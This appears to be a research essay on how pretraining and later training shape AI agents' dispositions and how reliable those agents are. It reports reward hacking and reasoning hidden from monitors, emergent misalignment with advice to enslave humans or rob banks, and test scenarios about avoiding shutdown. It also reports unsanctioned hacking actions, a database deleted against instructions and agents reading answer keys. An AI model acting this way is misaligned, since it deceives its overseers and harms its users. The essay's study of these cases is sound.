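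The steps of GRPO explain how this can happen. In eight attempts at a programming task, four might fail, three might pass the tests by a trick mentioned in the reasoning, and one might pass by the same trick without mentioning it. The grading program gives one point for passing and subtracts one for mentioning the trick. Only the attempt that hides the trick scores 1, and the rest score 0, so training reinforces only that attempt. An honest solution would also have scored 1, but none of the eight attempts produced one for training to reinforce.

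Google's run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic has also penalised reasoning by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Redwood Research also warns that selecting against reward hacking that developers can observe might push a model towards kinds they are more likely to miss.

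## Does pretraining settle what an agent is disposed to do?

A scoring program can train a refund agent only on the cases it scores. Eventually a customer will send a message unlike anything in training, such as an offer to split the money if the agent approves a false claim. The agent's response will then depend on its dispositions, meaning how it tends to act when its instructions and training examples don't determine what it should do. Pretraining might set these tendencies before later training begins. If so, they come from text that people rarely wrote to teach an agent how to behave.

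### One network, many characters

To predict a document well, a model has to infer what kind of person is writing it. A complaint from an angry customer continues differently from one by a fraudster pretending to be angry. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model trained only on text can infer the beliefs and goals of a passage's likely author, and that these inferences influence what it writes next.

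In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan and others distinguish the simulator, which is the base model plus the software that picks its tokens, from the characters it can produce. Some of these characters are unpleasant because the training text covers both good and bad human behaviour. They also point out that the difference between playing a role and acting for oneself matters less once a system can affect the world. For example, a refund agent playing a dishonest clerk still pays out real money.

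In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, extended this idea to finished assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. They propose that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

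This would explain some odd behaviour. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal, but making paperclips is a common example in writing about AI takeover.

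If the account is right, training on one bad habit should change unrelated behaviour when people with that habit tend to have other faults, and the change should be smaller if the context gives the habit an innocent explanation. Training on statements about an assistant should also change its behaviour, even without demonstrations. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never trained on examples of this.

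Evidence against the account would include behaviour that is implausible for any character in the data, and goals that persist whichever character the model is playing. In one example of the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed this in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues regard this as a failed attempt to portray a consistent character, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a scientist who gets it wrong. That is reasonable, but if every inhuman mistake counts as poor acting, no such mistake can count against the account, so persistent goals would be a better test.

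### Insecure code and bad advice

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Betley and others published in 2025. They fine-tuned finished models, including GPT-4o, by training them further on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. They then asked the models questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.

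*Nature* published a later version in 2026, and Scimex's *AIs behaving badly* gives its main figures. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80% of the time and gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others offered violent advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Betley and others also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't be the whole cause, because the second control taught that too.

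The persona account explains the difference by what each example implies about the character who wrote it. In the strictest version, training works like Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid c')\,P(c')}$$

Here c is a character and y is the answer in the training example. P(c) is how probable the character was beforehand, and P(y | c) is the chance that such a character would give that answer. The sum covers all the characters. With made-up numbers for three possible programmers, a few examples are enough to change which one is most likely:

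| Programmer | Before training | Chance of adding a security hole unasked | After 1 example | After 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 90% | 2% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 9% | 30% | 51% | 32% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 15% | 68% |

If a teacher asks for insecure code to show a class, all three programmers are about equally likely to supply it, so the probabilities stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. Developers can use this by rewriting the requests in their training data to ask for the bad behaviour, a method called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters, somewhat too strong, since fine-tuning also seems to change models in other ways.

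A rival explanation is that fine-tuning on narrow data damages the model's earlier safety training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it and the standard version on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of safety training can't be the main cause in this case. When asked for quick ways to make money, a standard GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment.

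Wang and colleagues then analysed the models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, in this case 2.1 million. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was more active in all the misaligned models. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, most of their malicious answers disappeared. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Changing the feature directly and observing the effect gives stronger evidence for the persona account than the models' behaviour alone.

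Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after fine-tuning on harmless answers in the same fields. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features. Many described fictional villains or people who dominate others, and some were sarcastic opinion posts.

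But fine-tuning on those documents mostly made the models incoherent and didn't reliably make them misaligned, even when the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers. Misalignment rose to as much as 10% when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers on the same themes, compared with 4% when it started from random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning might attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that AI-written examples do this efficiently. They can't yet tell whether the format or the wording makes the difference. Their search also doesn't prove that such documents created the features, because the developers haven't published the four models' training data.

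The exact rates deserve some suspicion. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on unpopular tastes in areas such as art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A rate of 5% may therefore reflect only fine-tuning on unusual data. Rates above 20% are harder to dismiss. Gupta and colleagues also criticise many studies for using 50 questions or fewer, but *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 and still found rates of 27% to 35% in models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data.

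Pretraining also seems to affect which questions a model gives misaligned answers to after narrow fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a pretrained model's internal activity as it processed each test question. They could predict from this activity how well aligned the answers to that question would be after the fine-tuning.

### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

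These experiments all start from models that others had pretrained. To show what pretraining itself contributes to a model's dispositions, researchers have to change the pretraining data. Korbak and others did this in 2023, when they built human preferences into pretraining. In one of their methods, a program labelled each piece of text as good or bad, and the model learned to predict text given its label, so that a user could later ask for good text.

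In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's behaviour depends on how its pretraining data portray AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

1. The first model received ordinary data.
2. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, including fictional machines such as HAL 9000. It flagged about 9% of the pretraining documents.
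3. The third received ordinary data plus about 1% of synthetic documents, written by other AI models, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act badly.
4. The fourth received ordinary data plus the same amount of synthetic documents in which AI systems act well.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to its own. The bad option always offers something useful, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often each base model, told that it was an AI assistant, chose the bad option:

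| Pretraining data | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers wrote synthetic documents to match the article scenarios but not the textbook ones. The good examples worked on both sets, so the fourth model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The bad examples made a small difference on the article scenarios and none on the textbook ones.

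Filtering helped much less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues note that their good examples often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained few examples of an AI in that position. Filtering may still be the better way to keep particular knowledge out of a model, such as how developers monitor its reasoning. Because so much pretraining text comes from the open web, even a small amount of data planted there can affect a model.

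All four models then went through the same later training, which involved imitating about two million conversations and learning from 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary data now chose the bad option 34% of the time and the model with added good examples 9%, so the gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25. But the model with added bad examples now did better than the one with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily remove a behaviour that the model has already learned to represent clearly.

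Because only the pretraining data differed, the experiment shows that pretraining can influence dispositions, at least as these scenarios measure them. But choosing between two written options is very different from handling a customer's money, and Tice and colleagues say that models this small can't do realistic agent tasks. They also ran each version only once and used no reinforcement learning. Their safety examples for later training came mainly from collections about misuse and toxic language rather than deception or power-seeking, so later training aimed at the same scenarios might have closed the gap. The good examples also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

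Adding the good examples only during midtraining, the last tenth of the base model's training, gave most of the benefit, so developers can use this method without starting training over. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability.

### How deep does later training go?

Some researchers think that later training changes only the surface of a model, partly because it is easy to undo. A few thousand examples of bad code or bad advice were enough to turn a trained assistant into one that recommends bank robbery. Tice and colleagues also cite Ji and others, who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining, an effect they call elasticity.

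Comparisons of models before and after later training also suggest that much of what a model learns in pretraining persists. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the finished one, so most of the features must have survived. In one study, under 1% of the features were new. Lu and others found a direction in finished models' internal activity that tracks how much the model is behaving like an assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Outside the chat format, a finished model can still behave like a base model. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued with code, as though the sentence came from a data file.

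Other results suggest that later training changes more than a model's manner of replying. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user tosses a coin to decide which task to give Claude Sonnet 4.5, a question about dice for heads or helping to poison a city's water for tails. The text breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's message rather than write its own reply. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the base model gave the two results about equal probability. Later training had therefore changed how the model predicted a coin toss in someone else's message.

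The new features may also matter more than their number suggests, since many concern refusals and false information, which are central to how an assistant behaves. And when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers in one experiment, a version without safety training became much more misaligned than the standard one.

Part of this disagreement comes from using "deep" for both how much of a model's behaviour changes and how hard the change is to undo. The coin toss shows that later training can affect behaviour well beyond the conversations it trains on. The fine-tuning experiments show that a little more training can undo those effects, whether good or bad. Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. A shop therefore can't assume that a well-behaved agent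 will stay that way when its model is changed. If the supplier fine-tunes the model on a few thousand of the shop's old conversations, and the workers in them often cut corners, the agent might learn to do the same along with their way of greeting customers.

It is less clear whether everything a finished model does comes from the character it plays. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. (Researchers call this picture the shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories.)

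An intermediate possibility is that the network learns to switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. Suppose developers train a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. Whenever the subject comes up, the model could play a character who lies, or it could switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character lies, but the model still misleads the user, and a test of the Assistant's honesty might not detect the problem.

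Reinforcement learning makes this possibility more serious. AlphaGo Zero showed that a network can learn to pursue a goal without any human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more later training will give models more opportunity to develop goals outside any character. They say they didn't notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers greatly increased such training, but this is an impression and not a measurement. The models that people had doubts about in 2026 had gone through even more of this training.

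### Doubts about unreleased models

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

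Anthropic took a calmer view than OpenAI that month. It published a 186-page risk report and said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic as saying that nobody can yet align such models dependably and that existing techniques merely "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Anthropic itself has described shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science".

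The most serious report is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which the news site Axios published on 24 November and which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

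Mills's sources are anonymous and the tests they describe are not public, so outsiders can't check how bad the results were. The report's two technical problems both concern later training or what the models do after it. One is that reinforcement learning makes more capable models better at gaming their scores, including by getting round safety measures. The other is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning produced a small example of this. Neither problem shows that pretraining gave these models bad dispositions. But if the sources are right, pretraining and later training together were not enough to give the models dispositions that their own developers trust.

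OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. It added that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Its point about internal models applies to its own practice, since Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had no plans to release an experimental model called Model 2, but that its staff were using it heavily for programming, agent work and generating data.

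## How reliable are today's agents when they are measured?

Outsiders can test the agents on sale, but not the models that Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested such agents in a study they presented in 2026 at ICML, a large machine learning conference. They were responding to cases in which agents that had looked capable in internal tests failed badly in use. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation.

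Aircraft certification requires more than a high average success rate. The US aviation regulator's target is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and it requires sensors to be tested at extreme temperatures. Rabanser and colleagues compared the rules in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and found the same four concerns in all of them: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They turned these concerns into twelve scores for agents.

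### Scoring an agent

Consistency means getting the same result every time on the same task. The study's example is an airline agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five and refuses it on the other two, under the same policy. If p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs of a task has a p̂ of 0.8 and scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. With 3 successes it scores 0.04, and with 5 it scores 1. It also scores 1 if it fails all five times, because the score measures consistency separately from success. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. A refund agent that always fails on gift cards and always succeeds on everything else therefore scores 1, while one with a 90% chance of success on each request scores about 0.64.

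Four readers found an error in the consistency formula used in an earlier version of the study. The formula compared the variance of the runs with the largest variance possible at that success rate, but it overestimated the variance of the runs. For 4 successes in 5 runs, it gave 1 − 0.20/0.16, or −0.25, which the program replaced with zero. Every task with mixed results got a zero, so agents looked less consistent than they were.

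Two other kinds of consistency concern how the agent reaches its result. One is whether it takes similar actions from run to run, and the other is whether its costs stay similar. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next is hard to budget for, even if it is right both times.

To measure robustness, the researchers divided an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, capping the result at 1. They gave tools a 20% chance of failing, renamed fields, changed date formats, and reworded each request five ways without changing its meaning.

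The study measures predictability using the confidence an agent reports after each task. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a shop can't use that confidence to pick out the cases a worker should check. The study therefore also measures discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 if confidence is random).

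The safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity}$$

where a severe violation counts as 1, a moderate one as 0.5 and a minor one as 0.25. An agent that commits a severe violation in one case out of 100 would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for this reason, since averaging it with the other scores would hide rare disasters.

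### Two years of new models

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. They also used 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which an earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times under ordinary conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set the randomness in its choice of tokens to zero, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and the load on the company's servers.

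Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost nonexistent on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, including these five of the 15:

| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency of results | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
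| 66.5% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The agent that succeeded on two-thirds of its tasks was no more consistent than the one that succeeded on just over a quarter. The least accurate agent was more consistent than either, because it failed so regularly. The most accurate agent also had poor discrimination, meaning that its confidence gave almost no indication of which tasks it had got wrong. This is a bigger problem than inconsistency for anyone who wants an agent to ask for help when it needs it.

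Comparing overall reliability with accuracy requires some caution because the two use different scales. Most agents already score above 0.9 for robustness, which leaves the overall score less room to rise. Whether consistency is "low", as the researchers describe it, also depends on what the agent is used for. An agent would score 0.84 if it got the same result in all five runs on three-quarters of its tasks and in four of the five runs on the rest. That might be fine for drafting code, but a customer service department would have trouble explaining the inconsistent results.

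Recent models are better calibrated and break fewer rules than earlier ones. The researchers suspect that developers trained for both, but can't confirm it. Agents mostly coped with broken tools, although some still did worse when a request was merely reworded. For every model, the most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Larger models usually did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller models were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs vary more. Models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that weren't, though their accuracy improved faster than their reliability. This fits the idea that much of an agent's reliability comes from training after pretraining. But the study compared finished products, which differ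 in pretraining, later training and size all at once.

The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. On τ-bench, each of the 26 tasks accounts for nearly four percentage points of accuracy. Setting the randomness to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

The researchers also found flaws in their own scaffold when they audited it. Agents working on GAIA could open a file containing the correct answers, and many had looked up the answers on websites that host copies of the test. Agents had also failed every spreadsheet task because a software component was missing. After the researchers fixed these problems and added newer models, they still saw the same general pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

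### Is reliability just capability under another name?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making models more capable guarantees consistency only if they reach perfect accuracy. They add that no agent is near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

The objection partly holds for consistency well before that point. An agent's average consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is its average accuracy. At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, at 95% it is 0.81, and at 99% it is 0.96. So an agent that gets nearly everything right can't be very inconsistent, whether or not its developers aimed for consistency.

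Nothing similar holds for the other three concerns. A refund agent could be 99% accurate on a test and do much worse when customers word their requests differently. Its errors on the other 1% could be delayed replies or payments of $5,000 to strangers. Even a very high average is little evidence of how the agent will handle requests that the test leaves out.

### Eight attempts in a row

The study also reports a large gap between pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) and pass^k (k successes out of k). For an agent with an independent 90% chance on each attempt, the two move in opposite directions:

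$$\text{pass@}8 = 1 - 0.1^8 \approx 100\% \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge 8 = 0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

If eight customers make the same request, this agent more likely than not fails at least one of them. A developer who reads only pass@8, which counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, would conclude that the agent handles the request reliably.

When Yao and colleagues ran τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them eight times in a row, so some tasks were well within its ability and others were nearly always beyond it. On the business tasks that Li and colleagues used in 2026, Claude Opus 5 completed nearly half on all 20 attempts. The tasks differ, so the two results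 don't measure progress exactly, but that consistency would have been remarkable in 2024.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

τ-bench cases are short. METR's time horizon measures how agents do as tasks get longer. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method:

1. Pay skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security experts to do each task, and average the times of those who succeed.
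2. Run the agent on more than a hundred such tasks, usually six times each.
3. Have people check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. Fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task, and read off the length at which it crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task's length, which we can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

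where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Most people quote the 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Kirgis (2026), a member of the Princeton team, argues in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* that succeeding half the time on a six-hour task is essentially useless, since three such tasks in a row would all succeed only one time in eight. At 80% each, all three would succeed about half the time.

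The choice of success rate makes a great difference. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. A company that gave the agent jobs lasting nearly five hours would have seen about half of them fail.

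### A constant chance of failure

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of these curves. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, and that a single failure ruins the whole task. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a sample:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

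This is LeCun's formula (1 − e)^n with minutes in place of tokens. At twice the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds a quarter of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, where h is the 50% horizon, so the 50% horizon should be about three times the 80% horizon. By the same calculation, it should be about 70 times the 99% horizon.

The GPT-5 figures in the first row below are from METR's report, as posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview are approximate.

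| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h | 4 h | 5 h |

In each case the agent becomes unreliable on shorter tasks than the model predicts, most strikingly with Opus 4.5. The likeliest reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR gives an example from tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. (Six runs can't establish "always" very firmly, because an agent with a 90% chance would pass all six about half the time.)

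Mixing easy and hard tasks has this effect on the curve. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 20 hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, with Ord's formula holding exactly for each kind. In an equal mix of the two, its success rate drops to 80% at about 21 minutes, because it already fails many of the hard tasks, but reaches 50% only at about two hours, because it still completes most of the easy ones. The 50% time is between 5 and 6 times the 80% time, a ratio much like GPT-5's.

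Mistakes in the human times would also increase the ratio by placing some hard tasks among the short ones. METR's 80% figures come from a fitted curve with a different shape from Ord's, so the two could differ somewhat even if his assumption were right.

For someone deploying an agent, the mixture is easier to manage than a constant risk of failure per minute across all tasks, which could only be reduced by giving the agent shorter tasks. If the failures belong to particular kinds of task, testing can identify those kinds, and the agent can still be given long tasks that suit it.

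### Why there is no 99% horizon

A shop might want to know how long a task an agent completes 99% of the time. METR doesn't report this figure. Measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, while Ord's model gives about four minutes. Both estimates are compatible with the same two measurements.

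Broken tasks would also matter far more when measuring a 99% horizon. If 2% of the tasks had wrong answer keys, even a perfect agent could not score 99%, and the audit of τ-bench's airline tasks found errors in almost half. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates. That's a reasonable guess about the trend, but a shop can't use it to determine how reliable the agent is today.

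In May 2026, METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, because the best models solve so many of the hard ones that few are left to show where they fail. The uncertainty was already large before that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In January, METR had raised its estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11% just by enlarging the set of tasks (METR, 2026).

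The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

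Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the more basic complaint that we can learn little from the chart, because its tasks are too unrealistic and the people who supplied the human times were too few and too unrepresentative. That goes too far, since the trend holds up well when the data are reanalysed. Still, METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work. A program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and very few involve mistakes with consequences like those of paying the wrong customer.

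### Messier tasks

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish has kept doubling about every 3.6 months.

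The results were much weaker when the work called for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, welcomed the new tasks and said the result didn't surprise him.

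Agents struggle with open-ended work partly because they fail to follow instructions. AI as Normal Technology reports that in the CRUX experiment, where the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to have their work reviewed and how long the paper could be. A program could have checked some of these rules in seconds. Agents that run hundreds of experiments without help are capable of keeping to a page limit, so these failures look more like unreliability than a lack of ability.

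### What happens inside OpenAI

The largest body of workplace evidence comes from the company with perhaps the most reason to want agents to succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help from the staff who assigned them:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
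| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

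The success rate doubled in seven months, but some of that gain may not come from better agents. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). In a hypothetical case where agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring makes up a fifth of their work, their overall success rate is 36%. If monitoring grows to half, the overall rate rises to 52% with no improvement at either kind of task.

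A task can also count as a success when a person had to help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The agents can still be useful, since a researcher can correct one in a minute and save an afternoon, but such a success isn't evidence that the agent could have worked unattended.

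### Nine minutes or six hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to calculate an 80% horizon for real work of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is generous because Naam adjusted it upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Forecasters often estimate METR's 80% horizon from a model's scores on other benchmarks. That method gives roughly six hours, 41 times the Google figure, and nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

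The forecasters extrapolated, but a horizon METR measured leads to a similar conclusion. Mythos Preview's four-hour horizon, from early 2026, is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though Mythos Preview is another company's model. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania endorsed Naam's argument as a reason to distrust exponential charts.

METR had already answered part of this criticism. Its human testers start each task without background, much as a new employee would, and it warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. Naam accepts this and cites an estimate that someone who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the six hours by ten gives 36 minutes, which is still four times Google's nine minutes. Messier tasks could explain the remaining gap, as could differences in how the companies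 judge success and estimate human time.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. This claim is less secure, because the delegation effect OpenAI warns about could hide progress here. If researchers come to trust their agents and give them vaguer or trickier 15-minute tasks, success on short tasks will stall even while the agents improve.

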